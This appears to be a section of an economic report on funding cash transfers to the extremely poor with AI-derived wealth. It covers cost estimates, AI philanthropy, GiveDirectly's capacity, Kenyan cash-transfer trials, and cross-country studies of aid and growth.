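Published estimates range from $170 billion to about $500 billion a year, mostly because they cover different countries and use different poverty lines. The 2025 version of the study covered 23 countries with half of the world's extremely poor people and put the cost at $170 billion. That cost was 5.5 times the reduction in the poverty gap, compared with 4.0 times in the newer version. CGD estimates $268 billion for countries with half of the world's poor and roughly $500 billion for the whole world.

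| Estimate | Coverage | Poverty line | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues, 2025 | 23 countries | $2.15 | $170 billion |
| Sahoo and colleagues, 2026 | 34 countries | $2.15 | $211 billion |
| Sahoo and colleagues, 2026 | World | $2.15 | $304 billion |
| CGD | Countries with half the world's poor | $3.00 | $268 billion |
| Sahoo and colleagues, 2026 | 34 countries | $3.00 | $347 billion |
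| CGD | World | $3.00 | About $500 billion |

Moving to the $3.00 line raises the cost in the 34 countries by 64 percent, because the World Bank raised the standard of living the line represents as well as updating it for prices. The same increase would raise the global cost from $304 billion to about $500 billion, which matches CGD's figure. CGD's $268 billion is probably the older 23-country estimate recalculated at the $3.00 line.

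The estimates agree fairly well, and adding eleven countries barely changed the global total, which was already about 0.3 percent of world GDP in the 2025 version. But $304 billion is the cost of ending extreme poverty under the old definition, and about $500 billion is a better estimate under the one the World Bank uses now.

### What the price leaves out

Sahoo and colleagues assume that all the money is new. If a donor paid for the transfers by closing clinics, some recipients would lose services that they now get free. They also assume that each dollar transferred adds a dollar to what a household can spend, that people don't change how much they work or invest, and that prices stay fixed. The programme would cost an average of 16 percent of GDP in the 34 countries, compared with aid of about 7 percent of GDP in 2023, so it could push up exchange rates and local prices. It could also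 expand local economies, which would lower the cost in later years.

Some of the surveys are old. Sudan's dates from 2009 and Yemen's from 2014, so neither captures the effects of the wars since then. Surveys also tend to miss refugees and displaced people, but giving every one of them $2.15 a day would add at most 0.04 percent of world GDP to the cost, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Changes in poverty are a harder problem, because families move in and out of it from year to year and even from month to month. Traits such as the type of roof a family has don't change when a harvest fails, so officials would need new surveys to keep the payments accurate.

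Delivering the money adds to the cost, but Sahoo and colleagues expect it to add little, since governments have registered households for about $1 to $3 each and payment companies often charge 1 to 3 percent. Charities' costs are higher. GiveDirectly reports in *What happens to your donation?* that its main poverty programme passes on 87 percent of each donation as cash. At that rate, delivering $304 billion would take about $349 billion.

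Growth should reduce the cost, but slowly. The study's cost estimate for 2030, based on poverty forecasts, is 17 percent lower than that for 2023.

Ending extreme poverty is also a much smaller aim than giving everyone an equal share of the gains from AI. Fan and Nguyen estimate that AI saves working time worth $2.7 trillion a year, about nine times the $304 billion. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to a chatbot and falls from $20 a day to $8 would get nothing even if the programme worked perfectly, because she would still be well above the extreme poverty line. If AI doubled the income of rich countries, an equal share of the gains would grow accordingly, but raising people to a fixed poverty line would cost no more than before.

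### How the bill compares with AI wealth

OECD donors gave $223 billion in foreign aid in 2023, so $304 billion would be about 1.4 times that year's total. The gap has widened since, as American aid fell from an average of about $75 billion a year in 2022–24 to about $50 billion in 2025, according to CGD. Aid already pays for vaccines, refugee camps and much else, so using it for cash transfers would mean cutting those programs.

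Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Four such quarters would bring in $261 billion, or 86 percent of the yearly cost. The industry's profits are therefore already on the right scale, but governments might not be able to collect them. They belong to shareholders, including pension funds, and a government that took all of them would leave investors no reason to own the company. A 10 percent levy would raise $26 billion, less than a tenth of the cost. Nvidia's profits also come largely from other companies' spending on data centres, which could fall quickly if those companies did not earn the money back.

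The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns 26 percent of the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson 2026) values the stake at $130 billion, while *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff 2026) puts it at about $220 billion, based on a company value of $850 billion. Paying out 5 percent of the stake a year would provide $6.5 billion to $11 billion, or 2 to 4 percent of the cost. Even that assumes the foundation could sell shares without lowering their price and would spend on nothing else.

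*La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (De Vynck and Tiku, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk have promised about $300 billion to philanthropy. If all of it went to the poor, it would pay for roughly one year of transfers.

A fund earning 4 percent would need $7.6 trillion to cover the cost every year, about five times Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026. The fund would have to earn that 4 percent after inflation and management costs, or the payments would shrink in real terms. A smaller fund might be enough if growth lifted people out of poverty, or if the fund paid large sums early to families who could earn more than 4 percent by investing them, though officials would have to know which families those were.

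CGD also prices a one-off alternative. "Graduation" programmes give very poor families an asset such as livestock, along with training, savings and temporary support. At $250 per person, reaching all 847 million people below the $3.00 line would cost about $212 billion. In most settings each dollar produces $1.30 to $4.30 of extra consumption, so the total gain would be about $325 to $1,075 per person, spread over years. That is a good return, but many of these people would still be poor, so the $212 billion would not achieve the same result as the yearly payments.

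### How much of the new money will arrive

The largest foreseeable source of donations is the wealth of people and foundations connected to AI companies. Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up the OpenAI Foundation's stake ($220 billion), the pledges of Anthropic's founders ($90 billion) and the money its employees have set aside for charity ($60 billion). She assumed the owners would try to spend 10 percent of this $370 billion, or $37 billion, each year. If the companies doubled in value and the owners spent 15 percent, annual spending would be around $100 billion.

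The rate at which donors give matters more than the value of their assets. Allardice (2026), in *The Absorption Problem*, notes that very rich people have usually given away about 1.2 percent of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield only $4.4 billion a year. Allardice, GiveDirectly's chief executive, expects these donors to give well above the usual rate, based on dozens of conversations with them, though he would benefit if they did. Fairless (2026), in *What if the third wave is a puddle?*, recalls that charities made similar plans around Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, but his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed and very little of the expected money arrived.

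Some of the uncertainty has cleared since the spring. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Most of the money may also go elsewhere. The estimates cover giving to every cause, including AI safety and animal welfare, and Pollard reports that at least one of Anthropic's founders plans to give to a savings programme for American children. Donors who want the most good per dollar may not choose cash either. *GiveDirectly's Cash for Poverty Relief Program*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, rates GiveDirectly's transfers as only 30 to 40 percent as cost-effective as the next grant GiveWell would otherwise make. Cash becomes more attractive once the better options are fully funded, which happens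 fairly soon. According to Allardice, the Against Malaria Foundation estimates the worldwide funding gap for bednets at hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### How fast delivery can grow

GiveDirectly spent about $100 million on its international programmes in 2024 and plans to be able to handle $5 billion a year by 2028. That would be a fiftyfold increase in four years, or growth of about 166 percent a year. If spending doubled each year, it would reach $1.6 billion in 2028.

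Even $5 billion would cover less than 2 percent of the $304 billion. After delivery costs, it would pay for about 4.4 million transfers of $1,000, the amount GiveDirectly usually gives a household. At 4.4 million transfers a year, and assuming five people per household, the charity would need almost seven years to make one payment to every household among the 150 million extremely poor people in the seven countries where it works.

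The charity has grown very fast once before, from $40 million a year to about $250 million during the pandemic in 2020. Allardice writes that this nearly broke it. Many staff burned out, and in several places the charity avoided disaster only by luck. Opening a new country takes one to two years, partly because a minister or president often has to approve it. In Uganda, where the charity had neglected to build relations with the government, rumours spread that it was buying votes. The authorities shut it down, and it took two years to recover.

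More money would solve some of these problems. For example, recipients need phones, and Pollard reports that GiveDirectly has raised investment for a supply chain to provide many more, at about $15 each. Money does less to speed up government permits. The charity also cannot simply enlarge its fraud checks. Allardice expects $5 billion a year to require a different system from the one that handles $250 million, and the new system has to be working before the money arrives.

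GiveDirectly says on its donation page that it is short of funding, not readiness, but its chief executive calls the sector "woefully underprepared". CGD's *How to Spend Your AI Philanthropy on Education* reports that GiveDirectly thinks it could only double its spending in a year, though with hard work it might manage a tenfold increase. In August 2026, replying to Fairless's article, Allardice put the charity's capacity at about $1 billion over the next twelve months. Nick Laing, another reader, doubted that it could do more than double each year. A billion dollars seems plausible, since it is four times what the charity managed in 2020 and the charity has had months to prepare. Reaching $5 billion by 2028 would then require a fivefold increase almost at once, and GiveDirectly has never grown that fast from such a size.

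Other organisations could deliver some of the money. CGD argues that donors could spend $50 billion a year well, across health, education and cash, by using institutions that are already large. The World Bank's trust funds, which hold donors' money for particular purposes, paid out $26.6 billion in 2025, up 42 percent from the year before. India spends about $210 billion a year on social protection. Mark Aiken, also replying to Fairless, points out that humanitarian agencies have decades of experience with sudden increases in funding, and that the 2026 plan for Syria alone has a budget of $2.9 billion.

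However, a programme can stop working when a government takes it over. In Kenya, researchers randomly assigned the same contract-teacher programme to a charity or to the government. Pupils learned more when the charity ran it, and the government's version had no detectable effect, which Allardice cites as a warning. Cash is simpler to deliver than teaching because its value doesn't depend on who sends it, but officials can still pay the wrong people or keep the money.

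The largest charities that deliver aid themselves spend about $2 billion to $3 billion a year, so moving $304 billion would take more than a hundred charities of that size. Most of a dividend that large would have to go through government payment systems, which are very cheap to use where they exist. India's government, for example, pays banks about half a rupee, less than one US cent, for each transfer under its rural jobs programme.

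## Randomised trials of cash transfers to poor households and villages

A dividend is only worth collecting if cash improves the lives of the people who get it, which economists have tested in randomised trials. Researchers choose by lottery who gets money, so recipients and non-recipients are alike on average before it arrives. If the two groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the money caused the difference.

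The most detailed trials took place in rural western Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly delivered the money. Two of its co-founders were among the researchers. Niehaus worked on the two largest trials, and Michael Faye worked on one of them. The teams for both trials registered their main measures in advance, which left them less room to pick flattering results.

### One-off payments and the neighbours who got nothing

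*The short-term impact of unconditional cash transfers to the poor* (Haushofer and Shapiro, 2016) reports on a trial in Rarieda, a poor district near Lake Victoria. Researchers picked 60 of 120 villages at random, and 503 households with thatched roofs in those villages received either $404 or $1,525 at PPP. Nine months after the transfers began, recipient households consumed $193 worth of goods a month, compared with $158 for similar households that received no money.

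Recipients also saved part of the money. They owned 61 percent more in assets such as livestock, furniture and metal roofs, according to *Improving Economic and Psychological Well-being through Unconditional Cash Transfer in Kenya*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in such trials. Revenue from their animals and small businesses rose by a third, though profits did not measurably increase. Recipients spent no more on alcohol or tobacco and were happier and less stressed, but the researchers detected no improvement in health or schooling.

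The third-year results were less clear, and economists disagreed about how to interpret them. The researchers could compare recipients with neighbours in the same village who had received nothing, or with families in distant villages where nobody had received money. Suppose recipients and distant families both spend $100 a month, while the neighbours' spending has fallen to $80. The comparison with neighbours shows a gain of $20, but the recipients are no better off than they would have been without the money.

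Something like this may have happened in Rarieda. Recipients were still ahead of their neighbours in assets, consumption, food security and psychological well-being. They also had 40 percent more assets than distant families, a difference of $422 at PPP or about 60 percent of the average transfer, but the researchers found no other significant differences between these two groups. GiveDirectly wrote on its blog that the gains had lasted. The World Bank economist Berk Özler replied in the bank's *GiveDirectly Three-Year Impacts, Explained* that the comparison with neighbours is valid only if the transfers don't affect the neighbours. The neighbours had lower consumption and food security than the distant families. GiveDirectly accepted in *Our take on HS18 revisited* that its post had lacked nuance. It stood by the result on assets and agreed that the other long-term effects were uncertain.

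Özler is right about the recipients, since the distant families are the better guide to what would have happened without the money. The harm to neighbours is harder to establish, because the researchers had not surveyed the distant villages before the transfers began, and by the third year they had lost touch with a larger share of one group than the other. But an earlier unpublished paper from the same trial found that neighbours' life satisfaction fell by more than recipients' rose. A dividend paid to everyone in a village would avoid some of this resentment, though people in the next village might still feel it.

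### What happens when a sixth of a region's families get cash at once

A later trial measured the effect on neighbours much more carefully and found the opposite. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2019) covers 653 villages with about 280,000 people. GiveDirectly paid about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households, in three instalments over eight months. In the peak year of payments, the transfers exceeded 15 percent of GDP in the villages that received them.

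The lottery had two stages. Researchers first divided the area into groups of villages, then gave cash to two-thirds of the villages in some groups and one-third in others. This let them compare places surrounded by a lot of new money with places surrounded by little.

Researchers typically interviewed families about 19 months after the transfers started. Recipients were spending 13 percent more than they would have without the programme, and so were households that had received nothing. These other households could spend more mostly because they were earning more in wages. They had not sold belongings or borrowed, and recipients had given them little. Revenue at local businesses rose by 47 percent in villages that received cash and by 32 percent in villages that did not.

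The *local multiplier* is the rise in a local economy's output for each dollar transferred into it. Egger and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 2.5 by adding up what people spent and 2.3 by adding up what they earned, over a little more than two years.

A multiplier above one is possible because the same dollar pays several people in turn. The researchers estimate that a household in this area spends about 76 cents of each extra dollar on things that local people make or do. A recipient who gets a dollar therefore adds 76 cents to the incomes of, say, a carpenter and a shopkeeper. They spend 76 percent of that locally, which adds another 58 cents to somebody else's income, and so on. The total is:

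0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2

People save the rest of each dollar or spend it on goods from elsewhere. The multiplier is much smaller in a town where people save more or buy mostly imports. If they spend 50 cents of each dollar locally, the same sum comes to 1.

Extra spending raises output only if somebody can produce more, and in these villages many people could. The average business outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, and most had only one worker. A miller who spends half the morning waiting for someone to bring grain can serve twice as many customers with the same machine and working hours, so he earns more without raising his price. If his mill were already busy all day, the new customers would bid up the price of milling instead. Edward Miguel, one of the researchers, cites evidence in a lecture, *Spillovers and General Equilibrium Effects* (Miguel, 2025),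 that employees in Ugandan welding and furniture workshops spend about a quarter of their time waiting for customers, eating or resting.

The multiplier is a rough estimate. The two figures average 2.4, with a standard error of 1.38, so the data are compatible with anything from about zero to five. The researchers could not observe how much the area bought from outside, and allowing for imported supplies lowers the spending-based figure to about 2. They also had few interviews from the first months after the payments, when families probably spent the most. It is fairly certain that the neighbours gained, but not that each dollar produced two more.

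The neighbours' gains went mostly to households that had been too well off to qualify. These families were more likely to own a shop or to have skills that employers wanted. Inequality in wealth did not fall, and it may have risen slightly in villages without transfers. A dividend could therefore help the poor directly while some of its largest side benefits went to people who were never very poor.

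A trial of a different kind of programme in India offers some support. Miguel describes the trial, which covered 157 sub-districts and in which officials used biometric cards to improve payments under the rural jobs programme. Wages, private employment and the number of local businesses rose, with no meaningful rise in prices, while large landowners lost income because they had to pay their workers more. The programme required people to work, so the trial is weaker evidence on unconditional cash.

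### Where prices rose

Prices barely rose in the Kenyan villages. Egger and colleagues collected prices for 70 products every month in 61 markets. The transfers raised prices by 0.1 percent on average, and even in the month when the most money arrived near a market, the increase was below 1 percent. In the most isolated markets, prices of perishable and bulky goods rose about 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

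The same researchers acknowledge that they cannot yet reconcile their results with those from other countries. In Mexico, cash transfers of a similar size relative to household incomes raised prices, though the effect was small outside remote villages. In the Philippines, a cash programme raised the price of protein-rich foods by 5 to 7 percent, so families outside the programme paid more for foods such as eggs without receiving any cash.

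Geography probably explains part of the difference. The Kenyan villages are on a major trade route and are more than four times as densely populated as the country overall. If a shop ran out of soap, its owner could order more from the rest of Kenya, where demand had hardly changed because the programme was worth less than 0.1 percent of national GDP. In a mountain village with one bad road, the trader with a truck can raise his prices before a competitor arrives.

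A national dividend would reach remote and well-connected villages in the same month. Relative to GDP, the anti-poverty programme that Sahoo and colleagues costed would be about as large as the Kenyan trial. But the trial lasted about two years, and the trial area could draw on a national economy more than a thousand times the size of the programme. Whole countries would have to import or produce the additional goods every year.

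The Kenyan result is still evidence against the simplest fear about cash, that sellers would raise prices until recipients could buy no more than before. That did not happen, even with a very large amount of money, in a place where goods could get in and workers had time to spare.

### Births and the timing of payments

The researchers later returned to the same villages to ask about births and deaths. *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 100,000 births. Among recipient families with a pregnancy during the payment period, deaths before the first birthday fell by 48 percent, from roughly 40 to 20 per 1,000 births. Deaths before age five fell by 45 percent.

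Mothers seem to have used the money to give birth in hospital and to work less around the birth. Hospital births rose by 45 percent, and women worked 24 fewer hours a week between the last three months of pregnancy and the third month after birth, a drop of about half. Most of the lives saved were those of newborns and babies whose mothers would otherwise have had complications in labour. Births also rose temporarily by about 10 percent, but this doesn't explain the fall in deaths, which was largest in families where the woman was already pregnant when the household learned of the transfer.

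The effect depended heavily on timing. If a family received its last payment before the final three months of the pregnancy, Walker and colleagues found no reduction in deaths, probably because the family had already spent the money. This supports paying a regular dividend, which would provide some money during every pregnancy. But each of the two main payments in the trial was $460, and a hospital birth in this part of Kenya costs far more than one at a local clinic. A dividend of $100 a year, or about $8 a month, may be too small to pay for a hospital birth or to let a woman stop working. One answer would be to let a pregnant woman draw a year or two of payments in advance.

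In its own calculations, GiveWell halves the estimated effect on child deaths. A reduction this large from money alone is surprising, and there is little other evidence to compare it with. A trial in Rwanda found an even bigger fall, but it recorded only 13 deaths in one group and 2 in the other, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

Which families gain most depends on what researchers measure. In the first round of results, the effects on spending, income and assets differed little by the recipient's sex, schooling or marital status. But infant deaths fell most in households predicted by a model to gain least in money. Walker and colleagues therefore warn against choosing recipients only by how much their consumption, income or assets are likely to grow. They cite a 2025 paper by Haushofer and colleagues as an example of this approach. A woman who uses the cash to rest before giving birth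 would appear to gain very little by these measures.

### A promise of twelve years

All of those families knew their payments would soon stop. A dividend would continue, and only one large trial has tested anything similar. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reports on that trial, which divided 295 villages in two Kenyan counties into four groups. Every adult in 195 of the villages, about 23,000 people, received money regardless of how poor they were.

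| Group | Villages | Payment to each adult | Still to come when surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | 71 | About $500, in two instalments | Almost nothing |
| Two years | 80 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly | Almost nothing |
| Twelve years | 44 | $0.75 a day, paid monthly | About ten years of payments |
| No payment | 100 | None | Nothing |

The researchers surveyed the villages between October 2019 and January 2020, almost two years after payments began. By then, adults in all three paid groups had received about the same amount. The two monthly groups differed only in what they expected to happen next, so comparing them shows the effect of the promise itself.

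In the villages with the twelve-year promise, the number of businesses outside farming rose by 25 percent, and their revenue after costs (not counting the family's own labour) nearly doubled. Most of the growth was in small shops. People did not work less overall, but they spent fewer hours labouring on other people's farms and more in their own businesses. Farm wages rose as a result. Total consumption rose by only about 5 percent, and nearly all of the increase was food. Protein consumption rose most among those who had been eating the least. People also reported less depression.

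The two-year group started fewer businesses and had less revenue, even though it had received the same amount of cash. A gap this large between the two monthly groups would arise up to 15 percent of the time even if the promise had no effect, so the evidence that the promise mattered is only suggestive.

How long payments last could plausibly affect whether people save to start a business. Suppose a woman needs $300 to stock a shop and can save half of her payment, or about $11 a month, so that she needs about 27 months. If her payments stop after 24 months, she will fall short, and she may as well spend the money on food or school fees. If they last twelve years, she can open the shop and still have more than nine years of payments left to expand it. Banerjee and colleagues found that people with the twelve-year promise were far more likely to join savings clubs, in which members pay in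 regularly and take turns to collect the whole pot.

A lump sum solves the same problem immediately. The lump-sum villages had slightly more businesses and higher revenue than the twelve-year villages, but the differences were within the range of chance. OPB's *It's one of the biggest experiments in fighting global poverty* (2023), a report from an American public broadcaster, nevertheless said that lump-sum recipients did best. The lump sum did do clearly better on these measures than two years of monthly payments. It also improved children's exam results, which the twelve-year promise had not yet done.

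Mental health improved in every group that received money, but less in the lump-sum group. The researchers suggest that people who had put their money into a business now carried the risk without any further payments to expect. In the first Kenyan trial, monthly payments improved food security more than lump sums did, while households given lump sums bought more roofs and furniture. So the best schedule depends on whether a family most needs a steady supply of food or enough money to start a business. An AI fund could let people choose. In an earlier GiveDirectly programme that offered the choice, most households took the lump sum.

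This trial is closer to a dividend than any other, but a promised dividend would probably have less effect. Each adult in the trial gets about $274 a year, nearly three times as much as a $100 dividend. The amount is also fixed, whereas a payment that rose and fell with the share prices of AI companies would be harder to plan around. And the villagers heard the promise in person from a charity already known in the region. If recipients doubted that a foreign fund would still be paying in five years, they would have good reason to behave more like the two-year group.

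The published results also cover only two of the twelve years of payments, which are due to run until 2030. Two years is too short to tell whether people eventually work less, move away, or raise children who earn more. The price data were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise in prices.

### How long the gains last and what they are worth

Kenya is only one country, and its mobile-money system is unusually good. The widest summary of the trials is a 2025 review by Crosta and co-authors, covering 72 unconditional cash programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. *End of extreme poverty* (Kharas, Faye and colleagues, 2026) describes the review as finding that cash on average increased consumption, income, school enrolment, food security and children's height for their age, and did not generally lead people to work less. As in Kenya, families spent more of the money when it came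 in regular payments and invested more when it came as a lump sum. The gains tended to hold up better while payments continued than after they stopped.

That last finding supports a dividend, but it partly reflects that the families were still receiving money to spend. One-off transfers have to be judged by what remains afterwards. In Rarieda, the only clear gain left after three years was in assets. Results from the 653 villages look more promising. *Long-Run Enterprise Responses to Redistribution* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2023) reports on them after five to seven years. Businesses outside farming had about 25 percent more revenue and 18 percent more profit in areas that had received more cash, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the analysis was preliminary. Village populations were 23 percent larger, which was significant. If people had moved in because business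 was good, that would be a sign of lasting growth, but it would also mean that some of the later residents had not lived there during the programme.

GiveWell expects the gains to fade quickly. As of October 2024, it estimated that a transfer in Rwanda raises a recipient's consumption by 76 percent in the first year, and that the gains over the next nine years total 134 percent of that first-year gain. GiveWell has seen preliminary results from the 653 villages that show more lasting improvement for families, but it gives the results little weight until other economists have examined them, partly because they conflict with long-run results elsewhere.

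Even so, GiveWell now thinks GiveDirectly's transfers are three to four times as cost-effective as it previously thought, mainly because of the evidence on neighbours and infant deaths. In GiveWell's calculation for Rwanda, about half of the total benefit is extra consumption by recipients, a third goes to non-recipients in nearby villages, and about 8 percent comes from saved lives. The rest consists of smaller benefits and costs.

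The benefit to non-recipients is the least certain part of the estimate. Taken at face value, the Kenyan trial's results imply that non-recipients gain 1.8 times as much as recipients. GiveWell uses 0.6 to 0.7 instead because the estimate is imprecise, the first Kenyan trial found no such benefit, and the effect is likely to be smaller in poorer and more isolated places. Accepting the full effect would raise the estimated cost-effectiveness of cash to four to six times the old estimate, but cash would still be less cost-effective than the next grant GiveWell would otherwise make.

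Few aid programmes meet GiveWell's standard, however, and a fairer test for many of them is whether they do more good than giving out their budgets as cash. *The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* describes a trial that tested this with Kenyan households. Some received farming advice, farm supplies or chickens, and others received cash equal to the cost of the programme. The results rule out large economic differences between the two groups. Cash recipients consumed at most about $4.25 more per person a month, or 10 percent. Giving people whichever option they had said they valued more made no detectable difference either.

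Cash did about as well as the chickens that experts had chosen, but not much better, which is a weaker result than supporters of cash might expect. It was also simpler to deliver, because nobody had to buy, transport and hand out chickens. That simplicity would matter a good deal to a fund paying people in dozens of countries. The comparison does not extend to vaccines or bednets, which protect children at a very low cost and which families may not buy for themselves.

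### From a few hundred villages to a country

Trials are good at detecting differences between people who got money and people who did not, but they miss effects that both groups share. All the villagers in the Kenyan trials use the same currency and live under the same central bank and government. If foreign cash made the shilling stronger, tea growers in every village would earn less from their exports, and a comparison between villages would show no effect. The programmes were too small to move the shilling, but a dividend for a whole country might be large enough to do so.

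The trials also leave out politics. A charity pays for a fixed period with money it already has. Nobody has to win an election by promising larger payments, and no finance minister has to decide whether to cut the health budget because foreigners are sending cash. Even the twelve-year trial has an end date and a donor, so it can't show how people behave when a payment is permanent, or when one they expected to be permanent stops.

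Results from stable Kenyan villages also do not apply easily to the places where most of the poor will live. Kharas and colleagues note that extreme poverty is becoming concentrated in a few fragile states. Goods there may take longer to reach a market, and a shop owner may hesitate to expand if an armed group could take the stock.

*End of extreme poverty*, by a group convened by the Brookings Institution and the Rockefeller Foundation, proposes testing cash transfers across a whole country. Philanthropists would spend about $1 billion a year on the test, preferably for five years. A government would run the programme with the evaluators, who would build in measurement from the start and define success in advance. An independent panel would review the results. The first steps are to find the donors and a willing government.

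Michael Faye, whom Brookings lists as GiveDirectly's chief executive, co-led the group. It also included the charity's communications director and Joshua Blumenstock, a co-author of the cost study. Their experience is relevant, but GiveDirectly would be an obvious candidate to help deliver the money.

The group calculates that if only 10 percent of recipients escaped extreme poverty for good, that would be 500,000 to 1 million people. This implies 5 to 10 million recipients, so a budget of $1 billion a year would give each of them $100 to $200 before delivery costs. Rwanda is about the right size, with about 7.3 million people in extreme poverty by GiveWell's figures, who would get about $136 each. Malawi has about twice as many, so the same budget would either give each person half as much or reach only half of them.

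Some people could lose from the plan, although the group calls it a "no-lose proposal" because millions of poor people would receive cash even if nothing else worked. The money would no longer be available for bednets or vaccines, and harmful changes in prices or the exchange rate could hurt a recipient country, including people who received no money.

The better argument for the plan is that researchers could learn from it. If officials drew lots to decide which districts were paid first, researchers could compare prices, wages and businesses across districts on a much larger scale than before. They could also see whether a government pays people as reliably as a charity does. A lottery among districts could not show the effect on the exchange rate, because the whole country shares one. Economists would have to compare the country with its own past or with its neighbours, and a drought or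 a change in the price of copper could easily cause the same change in the rate.

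## Country-level evidence on aid, growth and exchange rates

Economists look for the country-wide effects that trials miss, such as a change in the currency's value, by comparing countries that received different amounts of official aid. They have done this since about 1970, mostly to find out whether aid makes economies grow, and they still disagree.

The correlation between aid and growth doesn't show what aid does, because a country's economic performance also affects how much aid it gets. Rajan and Subramanian (2005), in *Aid and Growth*, found that extra aid worth 1 percent of GDP was associated with about 0.1 percentage points less growth a year over the long run. But donors send money to countries in trouble, so if a drought cuts a country's growth from 3 percent to zero and donors respond with food, the data will show high aid alongside low growth even if the food helped. The bias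 runs the other way when donors reward countries that are already doing well. To measure the effect of aid, researchers need differences in aid that are unrelated to how the recipient's economy was performing.

### Whether aid works under good policy

In the 1990s, two World Bank economists argued that aid does raise growth, but only in well-run economies. Burnside and Dollar (1997), in *Aid, Policies, and Growth*, followed 56 developing countries over six four-year periods from 1970 to 1993. They combined the government's budget balance, inflation and openness to trade into one index of policy. In simplified form, they estimated:

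growth = a + b × aid + c × policy + d × (aid × policy) + other factors

Burnside and Dollar found that d was positive, meaning that a dollar of aid does more for growth in a country with better policy. Aid had no effect in a country with average policy, while countries with good policy and a lot of aid did very well. Donors had made little use of this because they often gave for strategic reasons. If they had ignored those reasons and put twice as much weight on policy, average growth in the sample would have been 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points higher than the actual 1.1 percent a year. Aid also did not reliably improve policy. Ghana's policies improved as its aid increased, but Zambia's got steadily worse while its aid kept rising.

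The result influenced donors, but it did not hold up. Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2004), in *New data, new doubts*, filled in missing figures for the original years, added data up to 1997 and found that the effect of policy was no longer robust. *Aid, Policies, and Growth: Why So Much Confusion* later overturned the result using newer data for the same countries and years. It found weak support for the result in data for 1962 to 2013, but data from 1990 onwards suggested that aid could reduce growth whatever a country's policies.

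One reason for this fragility is that 56 countries and six periods give at most 336 observations, and few of them combine good policy with a lot of aid, so a handful of cases can determine the result. Donors may have other reasons to avoid badly governed countries, but this evidence is too weak to justify limiting an AI dividend to countries with good economic policies.

### Looking for aid that growth did not cause

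Struggling countries may receive more aid because they are struggling, which makes it hard to measure aid's effect on growth. Rajan and Subramanian tried to solve this problem by using donors' motives. Britain is likely to give more to Uganda, a former colony, than to Senegal, where France has more influence. Donors also tend to have more influence in small countries. Rajan and Subramanian used colonial ties, shared languages and the populations of donors relative to recipients to predict how much aid each country would get, and then tested whether countries with more predicted aid grew faster.

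They found no clear effect of aid on growth in three of the four periods they studied. In the fourth, 1990 to 2000, the effect was negative, but they advised caution because their method was least reliable for those years. Aid worked no better in countries with good policies, and no type of aid was clearly more effective than the others. They also calculated that economic theory predicts only a small effect, perhaps too small to detect in such noisy data. Their result is therefore weak evidence that aid does nothing, though it is stronger evidence against the claim that aid would transform poor economies.

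The method has a serious weakness, because the aid it predicts is almost the same thing as population size. Clemens, Radelet and colleagues (2012), in *Counting Chickens When They Hatch*, found a correlation of 0.93 to 0.95 between the two. Rajan and Subramanian were therefore largely comparing small countries with large ones, which can grow at different rates for many reasons besides aid.

Clemens and colleagues also thought earlier researchers had looked for growth at the wrong time. A new road can help traders within a year or two, but a vaccinated baby will not start work for many years. They reran three influential studies, including Burnside and Dollar's and Rajan and Subramanian's, with the same basic equations, but measured growth in the period after the aid arrived, compared each country with its own past, and counted only aid that could plausibly raise growth within a few years.

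With these changes, all three studies linked more aid to faster growth. An increase in aid worth 1 percent of GDP was typically followed by a rise in growth of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. The effect was negative in some countries, and it shrank at high levels of aid, which is a bad sign for a very large dividend.

Timing alone cannot prove that aid caused the growth. A reforming government might attract donors and then see growth three years later because of its reforms. In 2014, David Roodman reproduced the results of Clemens and colleagues exactly, but his further tests cast doubt on how robust they were.

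A World Bank rule provided a better test. Since 1987, the bank has used an income threshold to help decide which countries qualify for its grants and cheap loans. The threshold rose roughly with inflation, from $580 per person at the start to $1,175 by 2010. Crossing it does not mark any real change in a country's economy, but other donors also cut back when a country does so. Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Aid on Growth*, studied 35 countries that crossed the threshold and found that aid fell by an average of 59 percent as a share of national income. From the change in growth that followed, they estimated that extra aid worth 1 percent of national income raises growth by about 0.35 percentage points a year.

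A country might cross the threshold because of a temporary boom, such as a jump in the price of copper. When the boom ended, growth would slow just as aid fell, making it look as if aid had caused the earlier growth. Galiani and colleagues checked for this by allowing for past growth and by using a smoothed path of each country's income, and got similar results. A bigger limitation is that all 35 countries had grown enough to cross the threshold, so they may have used aid better than countries that stayed poor. Suddenly losing aid may also hurt growth more than gaining the same amount helps it.

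Galiani and colleagues review other studies that use more unusual sources of variation in aid. One used oil prices, which affect how much Gulf states give to mostly Muslim countries, and found a small effect on growth in yearly data but none in four-year averages. Another used party divisions within donor governments and found no significant effect. Researchers who used American wheat harvests, which affect how much food the United States gives away, found that humanitarian aid prolonged civil wars. Even so, a survey that Galiani and colleagues cite concluded that most studies since 2008 had found positive effects on growth.

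Aid has probably raised growth a little on average, and even a small increase can be worthwhile. If a country receives aid worth 1 percent of GDP every year for ten years, and this raises growth by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, its income at the end is 1 to 2 percent higher. The aid cost about 10 percent of one year's GDP in total, so if the gain lasts, it pays back 10 to 20 percent of that cost every year.

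### Sachs, Easterly and Moyo

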